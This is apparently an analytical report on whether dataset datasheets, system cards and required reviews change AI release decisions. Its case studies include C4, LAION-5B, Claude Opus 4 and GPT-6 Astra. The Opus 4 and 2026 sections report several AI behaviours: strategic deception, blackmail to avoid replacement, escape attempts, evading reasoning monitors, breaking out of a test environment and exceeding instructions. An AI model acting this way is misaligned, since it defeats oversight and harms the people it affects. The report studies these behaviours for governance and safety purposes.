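The researchers who documented C4 gave developers a real alternative by publishing a version without the word filter, which has 395 million pages. At least some developers read their work. *BloombergGPT* (2023) describes a language model for finance whose developers cited the finding about patents but still used C4 for 19.48% of the training text. That may have been sensible, since patents are unlikely to harm a finance model. The paper's description of C4 doesn't mention the missing dialects, which could matter more to customers.

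### The Pile

The Pile combines text from 22 sources. EleutherAI, a group of researchers working largely in their own time, finished collecting it in September 2020. Biderman, Bicheno and Gao (2022) published *Datasheet for the Pile* 16 months later. They said they didn't know some things, such as how someone else had collected the film subtitles or how old the subtitles were. They also wrote that the Pile was too large for them to check systematically that every text was what it was supposed to be. Two entries in the datasheet still have a placeholder instead of a date.

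Biderman and colleagues knew where Books3 came from. Their datasheet gives the source as a copy of Bibliotik, which it describes as a "private tracker", meaning a members-only file-sharing site. Anyone who recognised Bibliotik as a pirate library would have understood the legal risk at once, but other readers could easily have missed it. Biderman and colleagues suggested checking for copyright violations as one possible use.

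The datasheet may have deterred some developers or helped the Danish group that forced the withdrawal of Books3, but there is no public evidence of either. The makers had disclosed the most important fact about the books, but it took someone with a legal claim to get the books removed.

### 80 Million Tiny Images

MIT researchers built the 80 Million Tiny Images dataset in 2008, a decade before anyone proposed datasheets. They took nouns from WordNet, a large database of English words, and automatically collected images for each one. WordNet includes slurs, so some photographs of people had slurs as labels. Prabhu and Birhane (2020) found these labels when they audited several image collections for *Large image datasets*, and wrote that nobody had audited Tiny Images before.

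The creators withdrew the dataset within days of a journalist's enquiry. *Lero researcher finds racist and misogynistic terms in image library* (2020), from Ireland's science funding agency SFI, credits the research with the withdrawal, but Prabhu and Birhane describe it as a response to press coverage of their paper. The audit supplied the evidence, but publicity may have prompted the creators to act.

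The creators apologised in a statement quoted by The Next Web (2020). They said the dataset was very large and its images, at 32 by 32 pixels, were often too small for people to recognise. This explains why they hadn't checked the images, but not why they hadn't checked the labels. A computer could have compared the roughly 76,000 category names with a list of slurs in seconds. A datasheet question about offensive content might have prompted someone to run that check.

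### LAION-5B

In 2022 the non-profit LAION released LAION-5B, a dataset of 5.8 billion links to images on the web, with captions. Developers used parts of it to train the image generator Stable Diffusion. The paper *LAION-5B* (2022) includes a datasheet with 59 questions and answers. In the datasheet, LAION acknowledged that the dataset contained sexually explicit, racist and abusive material, and said it had tagged images that might be unsafe, but imperfectly.

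LAION also searched its dataset using a method that Schramowski, Tauchmann and Kersting (2022) designed in *Can Machines Help Us Answering Question 16 in Datasheets* to help creators answer the question about offensive content. A model picks out images that people might find inappropriate, and a word cloud summarises what they show. The method gives a general picture of the content but isn't designed to identify illegal images. LAION reported that a conference's ethics review had found no serious problems.

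In December 2023, Thiel's *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* reported that LAION's dataset included links to child abuse images. According to 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed* (2023), Thiel found 3,226 suspected cases, and outside experts confirmed 1,008. Fortune (2023) reports that he began after another researcher told him about worrying words in image captions. He used LAION's safety tags to decide which links to check, and compared images with digital fingerprints of known abuse material. The datasheet didn't reveal the problem, but LAION's published captions and tags made it easier to find.

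LAION withdrew the dataset immediately. In August 2024, it released a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B (LAION, 2024), after removing 2,236 links that matched lists from child protection organisations and Thiel. Many of those links were probably already dead. LAION concluded that automatic filters alone aren't reliable enough and advised anyone who collects data from the web to use such lists.

### Do warnings and withdrawals reach users?

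In its datasheet, LAION advised against using the dataset in any finished product and said that putting a model trained on the unfiltered data into production was neither safe nor responsible. But it released the links and captions under a licence that allows commercial use, and one of its two sponsors, Stability AI, sold access to image generators. Stability AI told 404 Media that it had trained its models on a filtered subset, so it could argue that the warning about unfiltered data didn't apply. A reader could reasonably have been unsure which part of the datasheet to follow.

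At least some researchers have used the cleaned version. *Structured Captions Improve Prompt Adherence in Text-to-Image Models (Re-LAION-Caption 19M)* (2025) describes a set of 19 million captioned images built from Re-LAION-5B rather than the original. We can't tell from one such project how many people still use old copies.

*Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship* (Peng, Mathur and Narayanan, 2021) examined 946 papers that cited at least one of three datasets of images of people, or a dataset or model derived from one of them. Microsoft's MS-Celeb-1M contained photographs of faces, and DukeMTMC contained video from the Duke University campus. Their creators withdrew both datasets in April 2019 after criticism. The third, Labeled Faces in the Wild, remained available.

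For *Facial recognition datasets are being widely used despite being taken down*, Peng, Mathur and Narayanan sampled about a fifth of the papers citing each withdrawn dataset. In the sample, papers from 2020 used MS-Celeb-1M or its derivatives 54 times and DukeMTMC or its derivatives 73 times. If the other papers were similar, the year's totals would be about 270 and 370. Some of this research may have begun before the withdrawals, since papers take months to write and publish. But reviewers could still have objected, and the researchers report that many of the papers that used DukeMTMC appeared at leading conferences.

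#### Why people kept using them

The data had spread too far for the creators to recall it. The original MS-Celeb-1M was still on file-sharing sites, and other researchers still offered seven derived datasets with images from the withdrawn collections. Most use in 2020 was through derived datasets, so a researcher might never have visited the original page.

The datasets' official pages would have helped little, because the MS-Celeb-1M website had only filler text and the DukeMTMC address no longer worked. Microsoft told a journalist that it had removed MS-Celeb-1M because "the research challenge is over". One of DukeMTMC's creators apologised for breaking research ethics rules, but not through an official channel. The licences had also disappeared from the official sites, including the one that banned people from passing on MS-Celeb-1M. The creators had removed the documentation along with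 the data, while many copies of the data remained elsewhere.

This is good evidence that silent withdrawals fail, but weaker evidence about clearly announced ones. The notice for 80 Million Tiny Images, for example, asked people to stop using the dataset and delete their copies, but Peng and colleagues didn't count later uses of that dataset.

Documentation is also hard to find through the papers that use a dataset. Of 60 papers that Peng and colleagues checked, only six gave a link or other directions to the dataset used. Peng and colleagues recommend keeping documentation online permanently, even after the data are removed, and posting a notice of the withdrawal wherever copies or derivatives remain.

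#### Licence terms that people ignored

Microsoft had allowed only non-commercial research with MS-Celeb-1M. Peng and colleagues found 21 GitHub projects offering models trained on it. Three kept that restriction, and the other 18 had licences that allow commercial use. This resembles the loss of licence terms on Hugging Face, but here there is some evidence of what people were thinking. In an online discussion, one person wrote that nearly everyone assumes data licences don't apply to trained models, because "it would be extremely inconvenient if they did".

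Peng and colleagues call this evidence anecdotal and don't judge whether the practice is legal. But the evidence suggests that some developers know about the terms and carry on anyway. Better documentation wouldn't change their minds, though a licence that explicitly covered trained models would make it harder for them to argue that the practice is allowed.

#### Warnings that come too late

Labeled Faces in the Wild shows how a dataset's risks can change after its creators have described it. They released it in 2007 for testing face recognition in research, when the technology was too poor for most commercial uses. Only three of the 38 test results added to its website before 2014 were for companies' products, compared with 41 of the 49 added after 2016. In 2019, the creators added a warning that the test couldn't show whether a product was suitable for commercial use, partly because it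 included too few people from many groups. Even a very careful datasheet from 2007 might have lacked that warning, because at the time the creators presented the photographs as unusually diverse compared with earlier collections, which came mostly from laboratories.

### Problems that nobody hears about

The five cases above may make documentation look less useful than it is, because datasets become notorious when nobody catches their faults before release. The cases are also a poor test of the original proposal, since only LAION-5B had a datasheet from its own makers in the year of its release.

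If the datasheet question about confidential information led the housing office to search the requests, find the entry codes and delete them, nobody outside the office would hear about it. The published datasheet might have one extra line about a script that removes codes, but readers couldn't tell whether the question had prompted the search or the team had already planned it.

Outsiders could examine these datasets because they could get the data, or at least the links to it. Prabhu and Birhane contrast this with JFT-300M, a collection of reportedly more than 300 million images that Google researchers used in several celebrated papers but that outsiders can't inspect. The training data of today's leading models is also closed, so a comparable problem there could go unnoticed for years.

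Few published accounts describe a team dropping a dataset because of its own checks, and the closest example here involves an audit rather than a datasheet. Google's developers trained the first version of their image generator Imagen partly on LAION-400M, a smaller predecessor of LAION-5B. According to Thiel's report, as quoted by 404 Media, they audited the dataset, found pornography, racist slurs and harmful stereotypes, and judged it unfit for public use. Google told 404 Media that it never released that model and that no later version of Imagen used LAION data, but didn't say whether the audit prompted the change. The developers had also already trained a model on the dataset, and datasheets were meant to help developers find such problems sooner.

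## Has documentation changed a decision to release or deploy?

Safety tests have delayed, restricted and cancelled releases of AI models, but public cases in which a published system card clearly did so are hard to find. The clearest decision against release came in September 2026, when OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra after poor results in alignment tests, before it would have published a card. In the system card for Claude Opus 4, Anthropic disclosed that an outside evaluator had advised against deploying an early version, but Anthropic didn't repeat the evaluator's tests on the version it released. Internal reports have more influence than public cards because the people who decide on a release read them first. Nearly all of this evidence comes from the companies.

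### Record, input or condition

A document can record a decision that people have already made, give them information while they are deciding, or be a condition they must meet before release. The housing office's system card could play any of these roles:

- *Record:* The director approves the launch on Monday, and an engineer writes the card on Thursday.
- *Input:* The director reads a draft, sees that testers jumped the queue in 31 of 100 attempts, and postpones the launch.
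- *Condition:* The office has a rule that nothing launches until the safety officer signs the card, and the officer won't sign.

To tell these apart, an outsider needs to know when the document was ready, who had to approve it and whether it changed the release.

| Role | When it was ready | Who had to approve it | Effect on the release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record | After the decision | Nobody, before launch | None |
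| Input | Before the decision | Nobody, though the people deciding read it | They may delay, narrow or refuse the release because of it |
| Condition | Before launch | Someone with the power to say no | The release waits until that person agrees |

Dates are the easiest to check, and the effect on the decision is the hardest. A release condition may change nothing if reviewers always approve, and an informal memo could stop a launch. A review that has never refused a model may still be useful. If a good review would stop one model in 20, the chance that it would stop none of the first ten is about 60% (0.95^10), so a short run of approvals is weak evidence that the review has no effect.

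### Claude Opus 4

Anthropic published the system card for Claude Opus 4 when it released the model in May 2025. The card mainly records a decision Anthropic had already made and the internal documents behind it. One team tested versions of the model for dangerous skills and wrote a capability report, and a second team wrote a critique of it. Both documents went to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who decided how strict the safeguards had to be. Anthropic's policy also required someone to verify that those safeguards were in place before the release.

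The tests changed the terms of the release. Anthropic hadn't established that Opus 4 could give dangerous help with weapons of mass destruction, but it couldn't rule this out, so it used stricter safeguards than for any earlier Claude model. These safeguards blocked every harmful response when Anthropic reran its harmful biology requests. Claude Sonnet 4, a weaker model released on the same day, kept the less strict safeguards. The capability report was therefore an input to the decision about safeguards, and probably an important one.

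#### The advice against deployment

Anthropic had also paid Apollo Research, a group that tests AI models for deception, to examine an early version of Opus 4. Apollo found that this version engaged in strategic deception more than any other leading model the group had studied. In some tests the model tried to write self-spreading computer worms, forge legal documents and leave hidden notes for future copies of itself. Apollo didn't think the model was capable enough to cause a catastrophe in this way, but it advised against deploying that version, even inside Anthropic. Fortune (2025) and other news outlets reported the advice within days.

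Anthropic replied that it had seen similar behaviour itself. It attributed most of this behaviour to the early version's tendency to obey harmful instructions in the system prompt, the text that sets up a model before a conversation starts. Developers had not yet dealt with that problem when Apollo ran its tests. Anthropic also thought the tests were artificial, since in most of them Apollo told the model to pursue a goal "at any cost". It still called the increase in deception since the previous model highly concerning.

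Nobody repeated Apollo's tests on the final model before Anthropic published the card. Anthropic relied instead on similar scenarios in its own automated tests, and concluded that the final model behaved roughly like others on the market. That conclusion may well be right, but readers can't tell whether Apollo would have withdrawn its advice. They also can't tell whether the advice led to the repair, because Anthropic already knew about the problem.

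Some unflattering results applied to the final model too. In one invented scenario, Opus 4 learned that an engineer was about to replace it and was having an affair. It tried to blackmail the engineer in 84% of runs, even when the replacement shared its values. Once it believed it had begun escaping from Anthropic's servers, it would generally continue. Anthropic added training against this very late, and the behaviour was still largely present at release. Anthropic published these results and released the model anyway, judging that the company's security was good enough to prevent an escape and that the model rarely started one.

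### Delays and limits in 2026

#### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra to customers later, and in a more limited way, because of what it found in tests. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported the slowdown on 7 August 2026. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) adds that this may have been the first public case of a leading company slowing a model specifically because of its hacking skills.

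OpenAI had two reasons for caution. In July, other OpenAI models had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face's systems. Early evidence also suggested that Astra might reach "Critical", the top level of cyber risk in the company's safety policy, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls Model Security With Sandboxing, 30-Minute Alerts, and Training Pauses* reports that OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, for two weeks on models it planned to release, and put its largest planned training run on hold.

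OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, dated 1 September, confirmed that Astra had reached the Critical level. The model could find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step. OpenAI launched Astra two days later, initially only for businesses, so that they could fix weaknesses in their own systems, according to Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026).

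The system card came out on launch day, nearly four weeks after news of the slowdown, so it can't have caused the delay unless an early draft was already circulating. Outsiders also can't tell how long the delay was, because OpenAI hadn't announced a release date.

The safeguards are better evidence of a real change than the delay, because a company that wanted only to appear careful could have chosen something less demanding. OpenAI says in its *Safety overview* (2026) that it began monitoring Astra for misaligned behaviour whenever customers used it with tools, which took significant computing power. It also required the model to pass an alignment evaluation before staff could use it.

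But OpenAI also released Astra with a known weakness. When testers told the model to evade the systems that read its reasoning, it sometimes succeeded, and its reasoning was less likely than its predecessor's to reveal incriminating information. OpenAI defended the release by saying that Astra broke safety rules less often than the previous model when no one was pushing it to. Users can now read about the weakness and judge that argument, but OpenAI had already decided to release the model.

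Some of the figures in these cards were wrong at launch. OpenAI corrected Astra's results on a medical test 19 days after release because someone had set up the test incorrectly. Anthropic corrected one set of results in the Opus 4 card more than three months after publication. If release had required approval of the card, the reviewers would have approved those mistakes.

#### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October but cancelled the release in late September. *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, attributed the decision to poor results in alignment tests. The model was more prone to deception than earlier ones and more likely to exceed its instructions in pursuit of a task. *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* (Moon, 2026) cites a New York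 Times report that the model hadn't met safety standards.

This is the strongest public evidence that a company's internal checks can stop a release. Cancelling a model weeks before launch is expensive, and an employee gave specific reasons for doing so. Those reasons concern tests, and OpenAI publishes a system card only when a model goes public, so the cancelled model had no published card. Someone probably summarised the test results in writing for the decision-makers, so an internal document may have informed the decision. Seven weeks later, OpenAI published the card for the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra.

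#### Other limits on access

Anthropic restricted its Mythos models to selected companies because a model that finds security flaws can also exploit them (MacRumors, 2026). Again, Anthropic based the limit on what the model could do and used the card to tell everyone else about it.

Governments can also impose limits. In June 2026, the Trump administration asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6 and to have access approved customer by customer, according to *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026). An outside request is easier to identify as a cause than a company's private deliberations, but this one concerned security, and a system card may have played no part in it.

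The timing of documentation matters most for models that people can download. The Hans India's *Sam Altman Confirms Indefinite Delay of OpenAI’s Open-Source Model Over Safety* quotes OpenAI's chief executive as saying that, once the model's weights are out, "they can’t be pulled back". If the card for such a model reveals a serious problem on launch day, the developer can warn users but can't recall their copies, so somebody has to read the card before the release for it to prevent harm.

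### Microsoft's product reviews

Microsoft's impact assessment is an older example of a review that was meant to be a condition of release. The company's internal rules require product teams to complete the assessment, which describes a system's purpose, the people it might affect and the possible harm. A central team gives extra scrutiny to sensitive uses.

In June 2022, Microsoft announced that it was withdrawing tools designed to infer a person's emotions, age or gender from a photograph. It also began restricting its face recognition service to approved customers and uses. After a sensitive-use review, it had already placed similar limits on Custom Neural Voice, which can produce an artificial voice that sounds like a real person.

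These are real restrictions on products that could have earned money, but it is less clear whether the written assessments caused them. Microsoft explained that experts inside and outside the company had questioned the science of reading emotions from faces, and those experts might have persuaded it without a written assessment. The voice product is a better example because Microsoft directly links the limits to the review, but its announcement doesn't show what the team had proposed before the review.

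A required review also works only if people wait for it. In 2022, Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 on some users of its Bing search engine in India before a joint safety board with OpenAI had reviewed it, although the board's approval was required. The public learned of this in 2024 from Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, and would probably not have known without his account. Microsoft at first denied using the model and then confirmed it.

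### OpenAI's review gates and safety cases

*Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, sets out OpenAI's current rules. A model passes through three stages: research in a closed environment, use by staff in their ordinary work, and public release. Before each move, it must pass a safety review of both the model and its safeguards. If the evidence falls short, OpenAI may stop training or withhold the release, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

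| Move | What OpenAI checks or adds |
|---|---|
| From research to staff use | Tests of alignment and of how easily people can monitor the model; filters against help with cyberattacks and biological weapons |
| From staff use to public release | More safety tests; fresh attempts to break the safeguards; outside tests for the most capable models; a second look at alerts from staff use |

The decision to let staff use a model may matter more than the decision to release it publicly. Once staff can use it, the model gains access to the internet, the company's internal messages and its source code, which OpenAI considers a major change in risk. There is no public system card at that point.

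When OpenAI updated its safety policy in 2025, it said that staff would write one report on a model's capabilities and another on its safeguards. An internal Safety Advisory Group reads both, estimates the remaining risk and recommends whether to deploy the model. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's leaders can accept or reject that recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees them. The process therefore requires both reports, but the leaders could approve a model despite a critical report.

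#### How a safety case differs from a system card

OpenAI has also introduced safety cases, which engineers already use in aviation and nuclear power. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a particular activity is safe enough. While a system card can report a bad result without drawing any conclusion, the writer of a safety case has to explain why the activity is acceptable despite that result, which gives a reviewer a specific argument to reject.

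According to the housing office's card, its product misses 8% of urgent requests from second-language writers. In a safety case, the office might argue that every tenant in danger reaches a dispatcher within an hour, because requests that mention gas, smoke or flooding bypass the model. The reviewer could ask about a tenant who writes "bad smell from cooker". If that message went into the routine queue, the argument would fail, and the office would have to change the product or make a weaker claim.

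OpenAI doesn't yet claim to meet the standards of those older industries. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which OpenAI published in September, says that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. It calls full safety cases an aspiration because each new level of capability can bring behaviour that nobody predicted. If a safety case relies on tests that the model can recognise or evade, a tidy structure could make weak evidence look stronger than it is.

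#### Has a review stopped anything?

The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra is the best evidence that documentation has changed a decision to release or deploy. OpenAI cancelled the model before publishing the November rules, but after introducing what *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026) calls a mandatory alignment-evaluation gate before wider use by staff. The reports don't make clear whether the model failed at that gate or in a later check.

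Two other interruptions began when somebody noticed what a model had done, and the documentation came afterwards. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October because a monitoring system caught a model reaching the internet through a configuration error. In the other case, IT Brief reports that OpenAI restored limited access to a model that had misbehaved during long tasks, after adding monitoring, changing the training and replaying some of the earlier failures to see whether the new controls would catch them.

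The November rules have hardly been tested. OpenAI published them the day after it launched GPT-6.2, and they were less than three weeks old at the start of December.

A company can also weaken its own conditions. Anthropic once promised to pause training if a model's capabilities outgrew the company's ability to control them, but Axios reports that Anthropic withdrew this promise in February 2026. The Decoder notes that OpenAI may adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, provided that the overall risk doesn't rise. One argument for this flexibility is that a pause by one company may achieve little if its rivals carry on. But a condition is much less reliable if the company can revise it when it becomes hard to keep.

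### Does the card matter if the test makes the decision?

The main objection to crediting documentation is that the safety test changes the decision and the card only reports it. The 2026 cases mostly support this objection. OpenAI slowed Astra before publishing a card and cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra without needing one.

People who favour mandatory cards can argue that companies behave differently when they know they will have to publish, because an embarrassing result is harder to ignore if outsiders will see it. OpenAI knew that launching GPT-6.1 Astra would mean explaining its poor alignment scores to customers, journalists and regulators. That might have made cancellation more attractive, even though the public reasons were about the scores themselves. The timing of the card doesn't rule this out, because people can act on a document they expect to write.

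The release of Opus 4 is some evidence against the reply. Anthropic expected to publish Apollo's advice and still didn't have the tests repeated on the final model. Publication may even have made the release easier to defend, because the company could say it had been open about the risk. A duty to publish results could also discourage companies from running tests that might embarrass them, unless the rules specify which tests they must run.

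The most suggestive evidence for the reply concerns manipulation, such as using a model to run influence campaigns. In 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the main risks covered by its own safety policy. In May 2026, it published a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how it meets new legal requirements in California and the European Union. The *Frontier Governance Framework* covers harmful manipulation, though it says OpenAI is still in the early stages of working out how to assess this risk. The law seems to have led OpenAI to include the subject again. This changes what the company examines but hasn't yet changed a release, and the duty to assess a risk may matter more here than the duty to publish.

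A company's internal messages could help distinguish the two explanations. If publication matters, some messages should show people ordering a test because the card has a gap, or arguing against a launch because of how a published result will look. If only the tests matter, the discussion should be much the same whether or not the company plans to publish a card. Court cases could make such messages public, but no court appears to have ruled on this question for any of these releases.

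Staff and officials have given only partial accounts. Jain's explanation of the GPT-6.1 Astra decision supports the view that tests matter most, but she was speaking for the company that made the decision. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had voluntarily informed the government of its plan to delay Astra, which confirms the plan from outside the company but not the reason for it.

#### Relying on the companies' word

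As with datasets, problems that teams catch privately seldom become public, so the known cases could understate how often reviews catch problems. But a company might also describe an ordinary delay as a safety measure, or use a real safety delay to advertise how powerful its model is. Lehane, who runs OpenAI's global affairs, cites the company's past slowdowns in an article calling for new laws. The Decoder mentions reports from other sources that OpenAI had greatly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4.

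Jackson credits OpenAI for cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra but argues that a private company shouldn't make that decision. Even if the decision was right, a company that decides alone can later make a bad one, and outsiders may not see it.

Outside reviewers with access to the company could provide better evidence. OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, on 16 November 2026, that Apollo Research, METR, Goodfire and Transluce would examine its models and safeguards from inside. The arrangements cover conversations with employees, the handling of disputes and the publication of findings. The assessors will be much more useful for this question if they can report what the reviewers knew before a release, what they recommended and whether the leaders followed their advice.

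## What happens when documentation is required?

A requirement can get documentation written if somebody checks for it before a paper or product goes ahead. There is much less evidence that requirements make documentation better or change what developers build. In New York City, where the responsible agency mostly waited for complaints, researchers found hiring-audit results on the websites of only 18 of 391 employers. The most detailed American rule, which required 31 facts about each predictive tool in patient-record software, ends on 28 December 2026, less than two years after companies had to comply. The US health department withdrew the rule partly because it had no evidence that anyone used the information, but the department hadn't published any measurements of use.

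### Who checks, and what failure costs

Developers can ignore Hugging Face's prompts without losing anything. If they ignore any of the rules below, they risk losing something, though the possible loss ranges from most of a market to almost nothing.

| Rule | Who must write | Who checks | Cost of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS dataset track, since 2021 | Researchers submitting a dataset | Peer reviewers | Rejection of the paper |
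| US health rule HTI-1, from the end of 2024 | Makers of certified patient-record software | Certification bodies | Loss of certification |
| EU AI Act, since August 2025 for general-purpose models | Model developers | The European Commission's AI Office | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California's AB 2013, since January 2026 | Developers of generative AI | Nobody in particular | No penalty in the act itself |
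| California's SB 53, since January 2026 | Developers of the most powerful models | The state's attorney general | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York City's hiring-audit law, enforced since July 2023 | Employers using automated hiring tools | The city's consumer protection agency | $500 for a first violation, up to $1,500 for later ones |

### Conferences

NeurIPS, one of the largest AI research conferences, opened a separate track for datasets and benchmarks in 2021. Authors have to describe the dataset and its intended uses, state its licence and explain how they will host and maintain it. The organisers suggest a datasheet as one format. Reviewers see this material before they decide, so an author who documents a dataset carelessly risks losing a publication that could matter for a job or promotion.

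Even so, many accepted datasets have gaps in their documentation. *The State of Data Curation at NeurIPS* (Bhardwaj, Gujral and colleagues, 2024) scored 60 datasets that the track had accepted between 2021 and 2023. It used a scoring guide drawn from data curation, the work librarians and archivists do to select, describe and preserve collections. It concluded that dataset creators needed to document much more about environmental footprint, ethical considerations and data management. Developers leave out some of the same subjects on Hugging Face, where nobody reviews the card.

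All 60 datasets had passed review, so reviewers evidently accepted papers with thin answers on these subjects. The rules may still have had an effect. The study didn't compare these datasets with similar ones from outside the track, and the same authors might have written even less without a reviewer to satisfy.

NeurIPS made the rules stricter in 2025. Authors must now submit a description of their dataset in Croissant, a machine-readable format, and the organisers can reject a paper without review if the file is missing. A program can check that the file exists and that its fields are in order, but not whether the people in the dataset agreed to its use.

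#### Impact statements and checklists

In 2020, NeurIPS required every paper to discuss its broader impact, including possible harm. Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos (2021) read 300 of these statements and found that they ranged from descriptions of a particular harm and the people who might suffer it to general remarks that would have fitted many papers. Authors wrote the statements after finishing their research, too late to change their choice of project, much like a datasheet written after data collection.

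The conference replaced the separate statement with a checklist in 2021. Authors answer questions about topics such as limitations, consent and computing power, and can explain their answers. The firmest penalty is for omitting the checklist, since organisers can reject a paper without one. A "no" doesn't automatically lead to rejection, which makes honest answers less risky, but a poor answer may also go unpenalised.

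The evidence on code sharing is better. Pineau and colleagues (2021) report that the share of accepted NeurIPS papers linking to their code rose from about half in 2018 to about three quarters in 2019, after the conference introduced a code policy and a reproducibility checklist. Code sharing was already becoming more common, so the policy may not have caused the whole rise. But publishing code takes work and lets other people test a result, so the rise is a change in what researchers do as well as in what they write. It is also easy to check whether a paper shares its code by following the link.

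Quick feedback may help authors with harder questions. In 2024, Goldberg and colleagues offered NeurIPS authors a language model that commented on their checklist answers, and authors used it on 234 papers. More than 70% of those who answered a survey found it useful, and 70% said they would revise their paper or their answers. These authors had volunteered, however, and may not have made the revisions they planned. The researchers also found that authors could get better marks from the model by inventing justifications, which would be a serious problem if a conference relied on it to enforce the rules.

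### The 31 facts about health software

American hospitals keep patient records in software that often includes predictive tools, such as an alert for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In a rule known as HTI-1, the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) required makers of certified record software to give users 31 "source attributes" for the predictive tools they supplied. ONC is part of the US Department of Health and Human Services.

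Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), a commentary on the rule, says the attributes covered who built and funded a tool, its intended use and patients, its known risks, its training data, its test results and its monitoring plans. Officials called the result an AI "model card", and it also included answers to some of the questions in a datasheet.

The rule took effect on 11 March 2024, and companies had to comply from 31 December, according to JD Supra's *Understanding ONC's Health AI Transparency and Risk Management Regulatory Framework*. Certification is legally voluntary, but hospitals need certified software to take part in some Medicare programmes. Nearly all non-federal general hospitals in the US and about three quarters of office-based doctors use certified software, according to a federal report cited by the California Department of Justice (2026). A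 company that lost its certification could therefore have lost most of its customers.

Beyond the card, HTI-1 required developers to manage the risks of their predictive tools and describe how they did so on a public web page, which they had to review every year, according to HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024). The software also had to let selected hospital staff write and revise source attributes. A hospital could, for example, add the results of its own test next to the vendor's.

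ONC expected hospitals with better information to choose more accurate tools, and estimated that better sepsis prediction alone could save up to $3 billion over ten years. This reasoning follows the familiar theory that documentation works by informing readers. The estimate assumed that hospitals would read the information and act on it, which are two of the steps most likely to fail.

#### Why ONC proposed to drop the requirement

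On 29 December 2025, about a year after the compliance date, ONC proposed a second rule, HTI-5, that would remove the source attributes and the risk-management duties. The proposal (Federal Register, 2025) begins by explaining that President Trump had revoked President Biden's executive order on AI and told agencies to review what they had done under it. ONC acknowledged that it had first proposed the source attributes more than six months before Biden's order, but said that they shared many of the order's aims.

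It then gave four more reasons:

1. *Nobody seemed to be reading.* Software developers had reported that most clinicians lacked the time or technical background to use the information during care.
2. *The benefits hadn't appeared.* ONC had found no published research showing that source attributes helped hospitals evaluate AI or use it well.
3. *The rule was uneven.* It covered certified software but not other companies selling similar AI to hospitals, and ONC had no power to cover them all.
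4. *It held back innovation.* Developers said the requirements were a burden and slowed the growth of AI in health care.

ONC wrote that it had no public evidence that "a single doctor, nurse, or administrator" had opened, recorded or changed a source attribute. It also had no public evidence that the requirement had led a hospital to remove a faulty algorithm or test one on its own patients. ONC concluded that it had been wrong to assume the information would be valuable to hospitals and clinicians deciding whether to use a tool.

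A government agency put a version of the model card into software used by nearly every hospital in the country, and a year later the agency said it couldn't find anyone who had read it. This is an unusually direct challenge to the case for documentation.

#### The missing usage data

ONC's argument rests on an absence of evidence, but ONC doesn't say that it searched thoroughly. It cites a letter from the EHR Association to support the claim that clinicians don't read source attributes. The association represents the companies that had to provide them. Those companies may well be right, since they know how clinicians use their products. But they also had an interest in ending the requirement, and the proposal quotes no figures from them on how often anyone opened a card.

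In its proposal, ONC gives neither a count of how often source attributes were viewed nor a measure of how fully developers had completed the 31 items. It does give figures for other features. To support its argument that doctors widely use a tool for reconciling lists of medicines, ONC reports that customers of one vendor, Epic, had reconciled 66 million medications, 7 million allergies and 40 million health problems. For two little-used security features, it counted the certified products that included them, about 35 of 707.

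The lack of *public* evidence is a weak sign that nobody looked at the cards, because the software companies were in the best position to count views. A hospital also has little reason to announce that a committee read a card and rejected a tool. Researchers had little time, too. Hospitals first had the cards at the beginning of 2025, so a study of their effect would have had to be completed and published within the year.

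But supporters of the requirement didn't have good evidence either. ONC's $3 billion estimate was based on what might happen if hospitals chose better tools, and nobody had shown that they did. If the cards had clearly changed purchases nationwide, at least one hospital might have said so when ONC proposed abolishing them.

#### California's objections

The California Department of Justice answered each of ONC's reasons in February 2026. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, had been asking hospitals since August 2022 how they dealt with racial and ethnic bias in the decision tools they bought. Many said they relied on the vendor's assurance that a tool was ethical and unbiased. Hospitals generally knew little about how vendors had built their models, and some said vendors treated important details as proprietary. Some hospitals had removed race from the data, but they didn't report checking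 whether this reduced bias.

These answers show that hospitals lacked information and that at least some wanted it, but not that hospitals used the source attributes once they had them. Bonta's letter also doesn't separate answers given before the cards existed from later ones.

The letter's other evidence of demand has the same limit. The Coalition for Health AI, a group of health systems and technology companies, received more than 150 responses to a survey of its members, and about 90% rated transparency about AI as important. But people who join such a group are probably keener on transparency than most hospital managers, and nearly anyone will call transparency important when saying so requires nothing of them. The Coalition also introduced its own model cards in 36 health systems, which is better evidence because introducing a card takes some effort.

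Bonta argued that if clinicians found the cards hard to use, ONC should improve them. That fits the experiments on ordinary model cards, in which a clearer layout helped readers understand what a model did. He also pointed out that vendors sometimes misdescribe their products. In 2024, the Texas attorney general settled with a health AI company over false claims about its product. A required card containing false claims wouldn't have protected a hospital by itself, but it might have made the claims easier to challenge afterwards.

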